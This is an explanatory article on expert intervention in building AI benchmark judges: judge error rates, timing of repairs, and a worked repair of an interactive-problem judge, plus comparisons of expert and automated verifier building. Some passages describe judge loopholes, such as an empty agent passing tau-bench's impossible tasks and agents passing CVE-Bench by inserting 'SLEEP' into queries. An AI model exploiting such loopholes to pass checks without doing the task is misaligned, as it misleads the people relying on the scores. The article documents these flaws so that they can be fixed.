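# Human expert intervention in building benchmark judging tools: how much is needed, whether it biases results, and how to document it

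## Judging tools and the points at which experts change them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a procedure for deciding whether a model has solved each one. The procedure is usually a program, because people cannot read thousands of long answers every time a new model comes out. This program is called the benchmark's *judge*, or judging tool. The term also covers test suites, scripts, written rubrics and anything else that turns a model's output into a verdict, normally pass or fail. Judges contain mistakes, and when someone finds one, a human expert often has to repair the judge, write a new one or correct its verdicts. Each of these changes is an *expert intervention* and can alter the scores that people later compare.

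The simplest judge compares the output with a stored answer, the key. This works for a sum, but it can reject correct answers when a task has more than one. Suppose four towns, A, B, C and D, have roads A–B, A–C, B–D and C–D, and the model must output any route from A to D. If the key is "A B D", the judge rejects "A C D", which is also correct. Storing both routes would fix this case, but some tasks have too many correct answers to list. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of topological sorting, which means putting jobs in an order where each job comes after the jobs it depends on. A set of n jobs can have up to n! valid orders, which is 3,628,800 for ten jobs. According to the paper, about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a programming contest website, have several correct answers. For all of these, the judge has to be a program that examines the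 answer itself. For the route, it reads the map and confirms that the list starts at A, ends at D, and that a road connects each town to the next.

### Kinds of judge

A program of this sort is called a *checker*, a judge that tests whether an output is valid when many different outputs are correct. Checkers also have simpler uses. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) mentions decimal answers, where the checker allows a small error such as one part in a million, and answers where "YES" and "Yes" should both count.

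When the model's output is a program, the usual judge is a *test suite*, a set of inputs with the expected result for each. A suite for a function that recognises leap years might contain 2023 (no), 2024 (yes), 1900 (no) and 2000 (yes). Without 1900, a function that only checks for divisibility by four would pass. Often the suite supplies the inputs and a checker judges each output.

An *interactor* is a judging tool that answers a running program's queries and then evaluates its final answer. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hidden row of eight zeros and ones in which the program must find the third zero. The program can ask a limited number of questions, each for the sum of any stretch of the row. The interactor replies to each question, keeps count, and accepts the run only if the program followed the message format, stayed within the question limit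 and named the right position. In some tasks the interactor may be adaptive, meaning it can choose the hidden value during the exchange as long as that value fits every reply so far. An interactor can go wrong in more ways than a checker, since one bad reply can mislead a correct program long before it gives an answer.

Two further programs produce and check the inputs. A *test generator* produces inputs that nobody could type by hand, such as a road map with 100,000 towns. An *input validator* confirms that each input obeys the limits in the task statement, such as a network having at most 1,000 nodes and no loops. Faults in either program can lead to wrong verdicts, even though neither judges answers, because a correct solution may crash on an input that the task statement excluded. Codeforces requires a validator for every problem. According to its guide for problem setters, an invalid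 test got into the 2007 world finals of the ACM ICPC, the main university contest. Invalid tests are more common when test construction is automated. Wang and colleagues ran validators over the 1.18 million test cases in CodeContests, a well-known dataset of contest problems, and only 67.1% passed.

Some outputs, such as a conversation with a customer, can't be judged in any of these ways. Instead, a language model may check the transcript against a rubric, a list of criteria like "the agent told the customer the refund amount".

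### How judge errors change a score

A *false rejection* is a correct answer that the judge marks wrong, such as the route "A C D" when the key reads "A B D". *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), an audit of tests of models that operate software tools, found many more. Agents completed their tasks correctly but were marked as failing, for instance because the judge required an exact match. A *false acceptance* is a wrong answer that the judge marks correct. If the route checker doesn't test the last town, the output "A B" passes. Neither error is rare. Three experts in the audit read the full records of 496 runs and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%).

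The effect on a score follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of tasks that a model truly solves, r the false-rejection rate (the share of its correct answers that the judge fails) and a the false-acceptance rate (the share of its wrong answers that the judge passes). Correct answers that survive judging contribute p(1 − r) to the score, and wrong answers that slip through contribute (1 − p)a. Hence:

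**observed score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a**

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this relation to language-model judges, with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The algebra is the same for any judge that returns pass or fail.

Zhou and colleagues measured both rates for several sets of tests, using 195,988 human submissions to 7,538 contest problems, half of them correct by the official verdicts. The tests in CodeContests failed 46.3% of the correct submissions and passed 7.7% of the wrong ones. Take a model that truly solves half the problems. Its observed score is 0.5 × 0.537 + 0.5 × 0.077, or 30.7%. AutoCode, the authors' own system for generating tests, had rates of 14.1% and 3.7%, which give the same model 44.8%. The answers have not changed, and the score has moved by 14 points. (A real model's answers may trip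 the tests at other rates than human submissions do, so these figures convey a size and would not predict any particular model's score.)

The two errors cancel when p equals a/(a + r), and the judge inflates scores below that point and deflates them above it. In Lee and colleagues' example, a = 0.3 and r = 0.1, which puts the crossover at 75%. With the CodeContests rates, it is at about 14%. The crossover matters for hard benchmarks, where p is small. If a model truly solves 5% of the tasks, and the judge has r = 0.20 and a = 0.05, the observed score is 8.75%, and more than half of the passes are wrong answers. An expert who fixed only false rejections would leave those passes in place and push the score further above the true 5%.

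Comparisons between models hold up better if both models face the same r and the same a. The judge then multiplies the gap between them by 1 − r − a. With the CodeContests rates, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 4.6, but the order stays the same. However, the rates can differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a language model judge two other models' answers to biology questions and found that 1 − r − a was 0.094 for one and 0.382 for the other. In biology, a comparison that assumed equal error rates for both models put the weaker one ahead with high confidence. A repair can create or remove such a difference, for example by accepting a format that only one model uses.

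### Outcome validity and task validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for benchmarks in which a model acts as an agent, taking many steps with tools. Apart from some items on reporting, the checklist rests on two conditions. *Outcome validity* holds when a positive verdict is equivalent to success at the task. *Task validity* holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability that the benchmark is meant to measure. In terms of the formula, outcome validity fails if r or a is above zero, while task validity concerns whether p measures the intended capability. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they assessed, seven had faults in outcome validity and seven had faults in task validity.

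Their best-known example is τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy. In the airline part, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer wants to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. The judge compares the final state of the booking database with the expected state, which for an impossible request is the original one. An agent that returns nothing therefore passes all of these tasks and scores 38%. An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model of the time, scored 35%. The empty agent solves nothing, so p is zero, the formula reduces to a, and its score equals the false-acceptance rate for empty answers.

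Zhu and colleagues first describe the case as a breach of task validity, but in their detailed findings they say it fails two outcome checks, which require a correct result to be too complex to reach by guessing or making trivial changes. Both descriptions fit, but they suggest different remedies. An expert who blames the judge can add a check that the agent told the customer why the change is impossible, which the empty agent would fail. If the expert blames the tasks instead, they may delete them, and the benchmark would no longer test whether agents can refuse.

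### What experts change

*Writing a judge* is the largest job. The expert starts from the task statement and works out what every correct answer has in common. Wang and colleagues report that human experts built tests this way for some of the problems in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

*Patching* changes an existing judge. CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack websites, had a judge that searched the database log for the command SLEEP, which attackers use to extract information by timing the server's replies. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query, whether or not the command ran. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated performance by 32.5%, and they corrected the design. Experts also patched judges for InteractBench, including the one for Codeforces problem 1847E. A judge that worked at release can also need patching later. In OSWorld, where agents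 operate a computer, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section broke because the websites had changed since release, and one leading agent's score in that section was 28 points too low.

*Adding tests* extends coverage without changing the existing tests. KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its test inputs but never their shape or layout in memory, and it overstated the rate of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. More varied inputs would lower the false-acceptance rate, but any invalid ones would raise the false-rejection rate.

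*Overruling a single verdict* changes the result for one answer but not the judge, so the next model to give the same answer will also fail. Vaghasiya and colleagues store their experts' verdicts separately from the official ones, so both remain available.

*Removing a task* changes which tasks the score averages. The *Benchmark* page for a cleaned version of τ-bench's airline tasks, on an agent leaderboard at Princeton University, lists 26 of the original 50. The rest had faults such as answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy or past dates that made the request impossible. Faults that reviewers overlook stay in the benchmark. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Veritas* that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and discarded 68.3% of them. A year later, 26 of the 500 tasks in the resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified,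 still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

### Before or after the answers

Any of these interventions can be either a *model-blind repair*, which the expert makes without seeing the answers of the models that will be scored, or *post-hoc regrading*, which changes a judge or its verdicts after the expert has seen the answers of a model being scored. The table combines this distinction with the previous one.

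| Change | Before the expert sees scored answers | After the expert sees scored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a judge | The expert works from the task statement and known solutions | The expert replaces a judge that mishandled a model's answer |
| Patching a judge | The expert fixes a fault that older, already labelled answers exposed | The expert fixes a fault that a scored model's answer exposed |
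| Adding tests | The expert covers cases that the statement implies | The expert covers a shortcut that a scored model took |
| Overruling a verdict | Impossible, as no verdicts on scored answers exist | The expert turns a fail into a pass, or the reverse |
| Removing a task | The expert drops a task with a wrong key | The expert drops a task that looks faulty in the light of the results |

An author who writes a judge cannot test it on the attempts it will evaluate because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, those attempts do not exist yet. Builders instead test it on a *verification pool*, a set of answers with known verdicts, often old human submissions. The pool shows whether the judge handles familiar mistakes, but it may contain nothing like the answers future models will give.

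One project can include both blind and post-hoc review. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents cope with emotional customers, reviewed all 580 tasks by hand and found 101 that needed correction before inclusion. As a further check, a person completed selected tasks that the evaluated models had failed in every trial. Because the models' results guided this second check, any resulting correction would have been post-hoc. Whether a correction is post-hoc also depends on the model. A patch prompted by one model's answer in March is post-hoc for that model but may be blind for another that first runs in June.

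Most of the dispute about bias concerns this difference in timing. A blind repair may still favour one model by accident, but the expert cannot make it do so deliberately. When experts regrade, they know whose score will change, as the maintainers of CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, did when they corrected its grading. The choice of which answers to reread can also bias the result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a search for faulty τ-bench tasks in which two language models read transcripts of runs and decided whether the agent or the benchmark was to blame. The models were instructed to stop if the run had not failed. Such a review can find false rejections but not false acceptances, so correcting the verdicts it flags can only raise a score.

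## A repair in detail: the judge for an interactive programming problem

Contest websites judge interactive problems on their own servers, and Codeforces forbids automated submissions. Li and colleagues had to judge 51,520 programs for InteractBench, ten from each of 16 model configurations on each of 322 problems. For every problem, they needed an interactor that would run on their own machines. The problems come from Codeforces (220), the ICPC university contests (61), the International Olympiad in Informatics or IOI (24), and the Japanese site AtCoder (17). The IOI publishes its judging programs, so the team only had to adapt those. Where no official package existed, language models wrote the first drafts, and human experts repaired the ones that kept failing.

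### How a draft becomes the judge

GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, two leading models of late 2025, first each write a test generator from the problem statement, and GPT-5.2 picks a draft that meets the format requirements. Running the chosen generator with 100 different seeds produces 100 hidden inputs, which then stay the same. The generator prompt specifies hand-made extreme cases for the lowest seeds and a mixture of random and deliberately awkward cases for the rest. The same two models then write interactors that read these inputs.

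Most interactors keep the hidden data fixed throughout a run, but adaptive ones can choose it in response to the program's queries. In Codeforces problem 2096G, for example, a program must find a hidden number between 1 and n by submitting a batch of lists. For each list, the interactor reports whether the number is in the first half, in the second half or absent, but it blanks out one of these replies. It may choose both the number and the blank after receiving all the lists. The InteractBench version tries each possible blank and uses the one that leaves the most numbers indistinguishable. It accepts the program only if that blank still leaves a single possible number and the program names it, so a program can't pass by a lucky guess.

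A model can choose between drafts of the interactor, but a draft must pass tests against actual programs before it is accepted. Each task has a verification pool of 45 programs: 15 human submissions that the official judge accepted, 15 that it rejected, and 15 mutants, each made by a model that adds a small fault to an existing submission. A separate program, the harness, runs each of these against the draft interactor and records every message. The draft passes only if it reproduces all 30 official verdicts and rejects all 15 mutants.

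Some mutants obey the interaction rules but reach wrong answers, for example because they misread a yes as a no, or stop early and guess. Others narrowly break a rule, for example by asking one query too many or naming a position just outside the allowed range. A small sample of human submissions may contain none of these faults, which is why the mutants were added. However, the mutants have no official verdicts. If a mutation left a program correct, requiring the interactor to reject it would push the interactor towards rejecting correct programs.

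The pool is also unbalanced. Thirty of its 45 programs should fail, so they can reveal only false acceptances, and just the 15 accepted submissions can reveal a false rejection. Suppose an interactor wrongly failed one correct program in ten, at random. All 15 would still pass about 21% of the time (0.9 to the power of 15), and the flaw would go undetected. Repeated attempts make this more likely, because every new draft for a task is tested on the same pool and only one draft has to pass.

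When a draft fails, GPT-5.2 turns the record of the failed runs into feedback, and the models try again. If the draft still fails after three rounds, the task goes to human experts, whom Li and colleagues describe as experienced competitive programmers with a background in interactive judging. The experts read the same records and revise the generator and the interactor. They did this for 31 tasks, just under a tenth of the benchmark. The pool consists of human submissions and altered versions of them, so the experts did not work from the answers that the benchmark would later score. In that sense the repairs were model-blind, although the two models that drafted the interactors are also among those tested. Li and colleagues compared the finished judges with the official ones on a few model-written programs only afterwards.

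### A problem that sometimes has no solution

Li and colleagues describe one of the 31 repairs in full. It concerns Codeforces problem 1847E, "Triangle Platinum?", from a contest in July 2023. PoPularPlusPlus (2023), one of the contest's two setters, announced the contest in *Codeforces Round #882 (Div 2)* as a rated contest for people with a rating below 2100. Codeforces rates the problem's difficulty at 2900.

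The interactor holds a hidden array, a row of n numbers that are each 1, 2, 3 or 4. The length n can be anything from 3 to 5,000, and the program knows it. A query names three positions and asks about the triangle whose sides have the lengths found there. Three lengths form a triangle if each is shorter than the other two together. Lengths 2, 3 and 4 do, but 1, 2 and 3 would collapse into a straight line. If there is no triangle, the interactor replies 0. Otherwise it replies with 16 times the square of the area, which is always a whole number. For sides a, b and c, Heron's formula gives

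**reply = (a + b + c)(a + b − c)(a − b + c)(−a + b + c)**

Three 1s produce 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 3, and the sides 2, 3 and 4 produce 9 × 1 × 3 × 5 = 135. Of the 20 possible combinations of three values, ignoring order, seven give 0. The other 13 all give different replies, except that 1, 4, 4 and 2, 2, 3 both give 63. A non-zero reply therefore usually identifies the three numbers but not their positions, while a reply of 0 leaves seven possible combinations.

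The program may ask up to 5,500 queries. It must then print the whole array or, if the replies can't determine it, print "! -1". This second answer is a claim about the hidden array, so the interactor must check whether it is true. An array is *ambiguous* if it has a twin, meaning another array that would give the same reply to every possible query.

The problem statement includes an example of this. *Triangle Platinum?*, a copy of the problem on the practice site of NYIST, a Chinese university, reproduces it in full. The array has 15 numbers. Five queries return 3, and together they cover every position except the fifth, so the other 14 numbers must all be 1. A sixth query combines the fifth number with two of the 1s and returns 0, so the fifth number must be 2, 3 or 4. No further query can determine which, because every query that includes the fifth number also includes two 1s and returns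 0 for all three values. The correct output is therefore "! -1".

Li and colleagues give two smaller examples. An array of four numbers allows only four different queries, and the table lists the reply to each.

| Positions queried | Array 1, 1, 1, 2 | Array 1, 1, 1, 4 | Array 1, 2, 3, 4 | Array 1, 2, 4, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
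| 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 135 | 135 |

The arrays (1, 1, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 1, 4) are twins because their first three numbers are the same and neither a 2 nor a 4 forms a triangle with two 1s. The arrays (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 4, 3) are also twins. Every query that includes the 1 returns 0, and the only other query covers the same three numbers in a different order. The program can already make all four possible queries, so more queries would not help with either pair, and "! -1" is the only correct answer for each of these arrays.

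### What the first interactor got wrong

The first interactor rejected it. When a program printed "! -1", the interactor checked whether any three numbers in the hidden array could form a triangle. If none could, it treated the array as ambiguous and accepted the answer. It also accepted the answer for arrays of three numbers that give the reply 63. In every other case it treated the array as identifiable and marked "! -1" wrong.

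The code thus assumed that a single triangle anywhere in the array makes the array unique. This is false, because the array (1, 1, 1, 2) contains the triangle 1, 1, 1 and still has a twin. The exception for 63 matches the first example in the problem statement, where three numbers give that reply and the answer is "! -1". The example with 15 numbers also contradicts the assumption, because its fourteen 1s form many triangles. Li and colleagues print the statement without its examples, so it is unclear whether the models had the examples when they wrote the interactor.

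Because of this mistake, the old code would reject "! -1" on every array of five or more numbers, since every such array contains a triangle. Five numbers with no triangle could include at most two 1s, because three 1s form a triangle. At least three would therefore have to come from 2, 3 and 4, and the only such trio that forms no triangle is 2, 2, 4. But any fourth number forms a triangle with two of these: 1, 2, 2 or 2, 2, 2 or 2, 2, 3 or 2, 4, 4.

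The fault affects scores because InteractBench counts a program as correct only if it passes all the hidden tests for a problem. One ambiguous array of length five or more among the 100 tests would make every correct program fail, so the strongest model would score the same as the weakest on this problem. The 15 accepted submissions in the verification pool would also fail, which is probably how the fault was found, although Li and colleagues don't reproduce the failed runs.

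### The experts' replacement

The experts replaced the triangle rule with a direct search for a twin. A full search would be impractical for long arrays, so the new code tries two kinds of small change and checks whether either would leave all replies the same.

One is to replace a single number x with each other value y in turn. Every query about that position also involves two of the remaining numbers, u and v. For every pair of values in the rest of the array, the code therefore compares the reply for x, u, v with the reply for y, u, v. If the replies always match, the changed array is a twin. In (1, 1, 1, 2), removing the 2 leaves only 1s, so the only pair to check is 1, 1. Both 2, 1, 1 and 4, 1, 1 give 0, so (1, 1, 1, 4) is a twin and the original array is ambiguous.

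The other change is to swap two different numbers, x and y. A query that includes both positions covers the same three numbers before and after the swap, so its reply cannot change. The code has to compare only the queries that include exactly one of the two positions, again by going through the pairs of values in the rest of the array. For (1, 2, 3, 4), the code can swap the 3 and the 4. The only remaining pair is 1 and 2, and the reply is 0 whether that pair is queried with the 3 or the 4.

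These comparisons depend only on how often each value occurs, not on where it appears. With four values there are at most ten pairs, twelve possible replacements and six possible swaps. Once the code has counted the values, the whole check takes at most 180 comparisons, whether the array has five numbers or 5,000.

After the repair, the interactor accepted "! -1" on ambiguous arrays and still rejected it on identifiable ones. Accepting "! -1" every time would also have fixed the false rejection, but then a program that printed it without making a single query would have passed every test. The new check reports ambiguity only when it has found a twin, so it cannot accept "! -1" for an array that has none.

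### Whether the new check misses anything

An ambiguous array could still go undetected if all its twins differ from it in a more complicated way, for example in three positions at once. Neither a replacement nor a swap would reveal such a twin, and the interactor would keep rejecting correct programs. To look for such arrays, Li and colleagues went through every possible array of three to nine numbers, determined which were ambiguous, and ran the new check on those. The table gives their counts, along with the number of ambiguous arrays the old code would have missed, which can be derived from its published source.

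| Length n | Possible arrays | Ambiguous arrays | Missed by the old code | Missed by the new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 60 | 24 | 0 |
| 4 | 256 | 84 | 48 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 135 | 135 | 0 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 228 | 228 | 0 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 357 | 357 | 0 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 528 | 528 | 0 |
| 9 | 262,144 | 747 | 747 | 0 |

Over all seven lengths, the old code would have missed 2,067 of 2,139 ambiguous arrays, and the new code missed none.

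A search that stops at nine numbers doesn't by itself prove anything about arrays of 5,000. There are about 10 to the power of 3,010 of those, too many for any computer to check. Li and colleagues offer no proof for the longer arrays and say only that they found no counterexample, but their counts are enough to build a proof.

For every length n ≥ 5, there are n³ + 2n ambiguous arrays, which gives 135 at n = 5 and 747 at n = 9. This is also the number of arrays that consist of 1s apart from at most one 2, at most one 3 and at most one 4, with at least one of these exceptions present. There are 3n such arrays with one exception, 3n(n − 1) with two and n(n − 1)(n − 2) with all three, which adds up to n³ + 2n.

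Every array in the family has a twin that the new check can find. If there is one exception, the code can replace it with another value from 2, 3 and 4, since all of them give 0 with two 1s. If there are two exceptions, it can swap them, and if there are three, it can swap the 3 and the 4. At length five the family has 135 members, and Li and colleagues found exactly 135 ambiguous arrays, so no ambiguous array of that length lies outside the family.

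If a longer array has a twin, the two differ at some position. Keeping only that position and any four others leaves two shortened arrays that still differ and still produce the same replies. The five numbers kept from the original are therefore an ambiguous array of length five, so they must belong to the family. If the longer array had two 2s, both could be among the five numbers kept, and those numbers would fall outside the family, which is impossible. The same argument rules out two 3s and two 4s. The longer array therefore belongs to the family too, so the new check detects it and is correct at every length the problem allows.

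The enumeration settles whether the code can tell an ambiguous array from an identifiable one, but it did not test the rest of the interactor. Li and colleagues give verdicts only for programs that print "! -1". On an ambiguous array, a program could instead guess among the arrays that fit the replies and happen to print the right one. Under the problem's rules this is a wrong answer, because the program could not have known which array was right. The published code does not show whether the repaired interactor rejects such a guess.

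The formula also shows how easily the pool could have missed the original fault. Ambiguous arrays quickly become rare as n grows, falling from 13% of all arrays at length five to 0.3% at length nine and about one in 137 million at length 20. A generator that picked long arrays at random would practically never produce one. All 15 accepted submissions would then have passed the first interactor, and adding more submissions to the pool would not have helped. The faulty code would not have harmed correct programs, since no test would have triggered it, but a program that did not handle the "! -1" case could have passed. The judge for this problem can be no better than its test generator, so it makes sense that the experts could revise both the generator and the interactor.

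Li and colleagues call the case representative, but they chose it themselves and do not describe the other 30. The page for the released data, Hugging Face's *InteractBench Dataset*, does not list them either. The repair they chose is also unusually easy to verify, because four possible values and short arrays make an exhaustive search quick. In one test for another problem in the benchmark, Codeforces 2036G, one of the three targets is 288,230,376,151,711,744. An expert repairing that interactor could not try every case and would have to rely on a proof or a sample of tests.

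## How much expert work judging tools have needed

Li and colleagues needed experts for 31 of InteractBench's 322 problems, or 9.6%. Some other projects report the number of experts, some report the number of corrections, and one reports weeks of work. Several use no experts and accept judges that are sometimes wrong. How much work a judge needs depends mainly on whether an official judge is available, whether the task has many valid answers or involves interaction, and how precisely the task statement defines success.

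### When the official judge is out of reach

Few contests publish their tests. *AetherCode* (2025) reports that two earlier benchmarks, CodeELO and LiveCodeBench Pro, therefore sent models' programs to Codeforces to be judged. They didn't need a judge of their own, but Codeforces bans automated submissions and limits how often anyone can submit.

The AetherCode team, which includes researchers at ByteDance, wanted tests that anyone could run. They took 456 problems from informatics olympiads and university contests and reused official tests where these existed. For the other problems, they generated tests with the system Wang and colleagues built for CodeContests+, and people checked each input validator by hand. The team also collected more than 30,000 human solutions, with at least 5 correct and 20 wrong ones for each problem.

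The generated tests let some of the wrong solutions pass, so the team recruited 67 competitive programmers to write tests that those solutions would fail. Most had Codeforces ratings above 2000, and one was above 2600. A smaller team then audited the tests for all 456 problems. Each member had won at least three ICPC gold medals and had set contest problems for at least two years. Experts also reviewed the checkers used for problems with several valid outputs.

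The finished tests accept every correct solution in the collection and reject every wrong one. However, the experts wrote the tests to reject those same wrong solutions, so the perfect rejection rate confirms that they met that goal but is weak evidence that the tests would reject new wrong programs. Some problems also have few correct solutions to check the tests with. For a problem with five, a test suite that wrongly failed 45% of correct programs would still accept all five about one time in twenty (0.55 to the power of 5).

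*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human experts at writing tests that expose wrong programs. When shown a wrong program and asked for one input that would make it fail, the best of 19 models succeeded 43.8% of the time, while two human experts averaged 93.3% on a sample of 20 problems. The gap almost disappeared when they wrote 20 tests for a problem without seeing any program. The best model's tests caught 95.7% of the wrong programs, and the experts' tests caught 97.2%. The experts' advantage was therefore in breaking a particular program, which is what AetherCode's 67 programmers had to do. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap is probably smaller now.

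### Many valid answers and interaction

In *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote a checker for each of 700 problems with many valid answers, then reviewed its own code for logical faults. Fu and colleagues counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 generated tests. The number of valid checkers rose from 334 (47.7%) before the review to 426 (60.9%) after it. They report this as a 27.5% gain, which is relative to the original 334, but the share of all 700 checkers that were valid rose by 13 percentage points.

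That left 274 problems, or 39%, without a valid checker. The share was much lower in InteractBench, but its models had up to three rounds of repair and were given records of the failed runs, whereas the Klear-CodeTest model reviewed its code once, from the problem description. The difference therefore doesn't show that interactors are easier to write. The standards also differ. The definition of a valid checker in Klear-CodeTest doesn't mention wrong outputs, so if the 100 tests contained only correct outputs, a checker that accepted everything would count as valid.

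CodeContests+ also relies on checkers written by a model. If a problem has a single answer, the model picks a ready-made checker, such as one that compares decimals within a tolerance. Otherwise it writes its own, which must accept the sample output from the problem statement. Wang and colleagues found that some checkers were still wrong after this test, mainly on problems with many answers, and that most of these mistakes were false rejections. They published each problem's error rates so that users could drop the worst problems, rather than bringing in experts to repair the checkers. They also removed interactive problems from the dataset.

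AutoCode handles interactive problems without experts. Zhou and colleagues have a model write three candidate interactors and run each against a correct solution and several mutants of it. They keep the candidate that accepts the correct solution and rejects the most mutants. For checkers, they choose among three candidates using 40 trial outputs that the model also wrote. They tested the resulting judges on 720 recent Codeforces problems, some interactive, with 33 model-written programs for each. The judges agreed with the official verdict 98.7% of the time. On a set of 7,538 problems, agreement was 91.1%, but those judges came from an older model and the programs were human submissions.

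Agreement is lower than 98.7% when counted by problem. The judges matched all 33 official verdicts on 85.6% of the 720 problems, so about 104 problems had at least one wrong verdict. Under InteractBench's stricter rule, the judges for those problems would have gone back for repair, and some would probably have reached an expert. A builder who tolerates a few wrong verdicts can do without experts, so the amount of expert work depends partly on how strict the builder is.

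### When the task statement is vague

Unlike contest problems, ordinary software requests often don't define a correct answer. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found this when they built *E2EDev*, a benchmark in which models write whole web applications. They started from 46 existing applications. Agents based on GPT-4o read the source code and drafted requirements, test cases in plain language, and a script for each test case that clicks through the application. If a script failed, an agent could revise it up to six times. About 20% of the test cases reached this limit, and a person then finished the script.

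This fallback resembles the one in InteractBench, but people had done much of the work before the scripts existed. Five software testing experts revised about 20% of the requirements and nearly half of the test cases. Liu and colleagues attribute the high figure for test cases to vague wording, which made it hard to turn a description into working code. The work took an average of 3.5 hours per project, or about 160 hours for the whole benchmark if the figure counts working time and not elapsed time. The language model cost about $0.48 per project.

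An earlier attempt relied more on people. Five annotators used a chatbot to write requirements and tests, and each finished about half of the ten projects assigned to them in a week. They produced 6.5 test cases per project, compared with about 15 under the later method, and agreed poorly with one another. However, the annotators had no background in software testing, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from automation.

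### An expert and an automated agent build the same judge

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) directly compared expert and automated work. Its judge, the Universal Verifier, checks whether an agent has completed a web task, such as booking a table. It writes a rubric for the task, finds the screenshots relevant to each criterion, scores the run and then determines whether the agent met the user's goal. The first author, who works at Microsoft Research, developed the judge in 32 experiments over three weeks. It has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of instructions to language models.

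Much of the work concerned vague tasks. In one, an agent had to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then look up songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric required the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had asked for. The run failed with 5 of 9 points, but passed with 5 of 6 once those three criteria were removed. The researchers estimated that better rubrics accounted for about half of the total improvement.

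They then gave the job to an automated agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. They deleted the expert's instructions but left the code in place, and told the agent the design principles the expert had worked out. The agent finished in about a day.

To compare the two versions, they measured agreement with human labels on 140 runs using *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. Let pₒ be the share of runs on which the judge and the human agree, and pₑ the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same number of passes at random. Then

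**κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)**

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the judge and the human each pass half of the runs, they would agree on 50% by chance, so agreement of 85% gives κ = 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7, and agreement of 77.5% gives 0.55.

In the study, the expert's version reached about 0.7, and the agent's levelled off at around 0.55. If half of the runs were successes, the gap would be about ten verdicts in 140.

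Rosset and colleagues sum this up as 70% of expert quality in 5% of the time. One day is about 5% of three weeks, but the agent's kappa of 0.55 is 79% of the expert's 0.7, and they don't explain how they arrived at 70%. The agent's kappa would have to be 0.49 to match that figure. Any such percentage also depends on the measure. In the example above, the agent's raw agreement would be 91% of the expert's.

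Chance also affects the comparison, because the judge relies on language models whose output varies. The same instructions produced kappas from 0.64 to 0.71. The finished Universal Verifier averaged 0.64 over three evaluations of these 140 runs, so the expert's 0.7 may have been a lucky result.

The agent also started with the expert's code and principles, and might have done worse than 0.55 without them. But it had to undo any change that raised the false-acceptance rate, even if overall agreement improved. This rule may be one reason the researchers describe its edits as cautious and incremental. The expert made larger changes. After seeing the judge fail many runs over trivial points, he added a general rule separating minor faults from critical ones.

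In a further test, the agent started from the expert's best version and exceeded the expert's highest score. The researchers show this gain in a chart but don't state its size. The agent kept four of the ten changes it tried, including one it had earlier rejected because it compared the result with an unusually high score. The researchers conclude that experts find the main principles and automation is good at fine-tuning. The evidence for the claim about fine-tuning is weak, since a small gain would be hard to distinguish from variation between identical runs.

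After three weeks of expert work, the Universal Verifier still made many errors. On the 140 runs, it passed only about 1% of the failures but rejected 32% of the successes. An agent that truly completed half of its tasks would score 34.5% by the formula for observed scores.

The researchers also report that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. They base this on a second set of 106 runs, where kappa was 0.58 between the verifier and the human labels and 0.53 to 0.57 between two annotators. But the annotators gave the labels behind the 0.58 after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. With the labels they gave beforehand, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, against 0.57 between annotators. The annotators changed 34 verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. Some changes corrected oversights, such as one annotator missing a cheaper car that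 was still visible in the search results. In other cases, the annotators may have just deferred to the verifier.

### Generating a judge for each task

Unlike the Universal Verifier, which is one judge for many tasks, Zhang and colleagues' system, Veritas, automatically writes a separate judge for each task. It gives a coding agent the task and its starting environment, but no reference solution or attempts at the task. The agent also receives a list of the evidence the judge will see, a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and law, and nine principles for writing judges. One principle is that a correct answer must pass even if its form differs from the expected one.

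The researchers compared Veritas with seven general-purpose coding agents, all running the same language model, GLM-5.2. Veritas agreed best with the official verdicts on all four benchmarks that score agents by the results of their actions. Its kappa, with missing verdicts counted as errors, ranged from 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, to 0.79 on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. But with GPT-5.6-sol as the model, OpenAI's own coding agent did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them.

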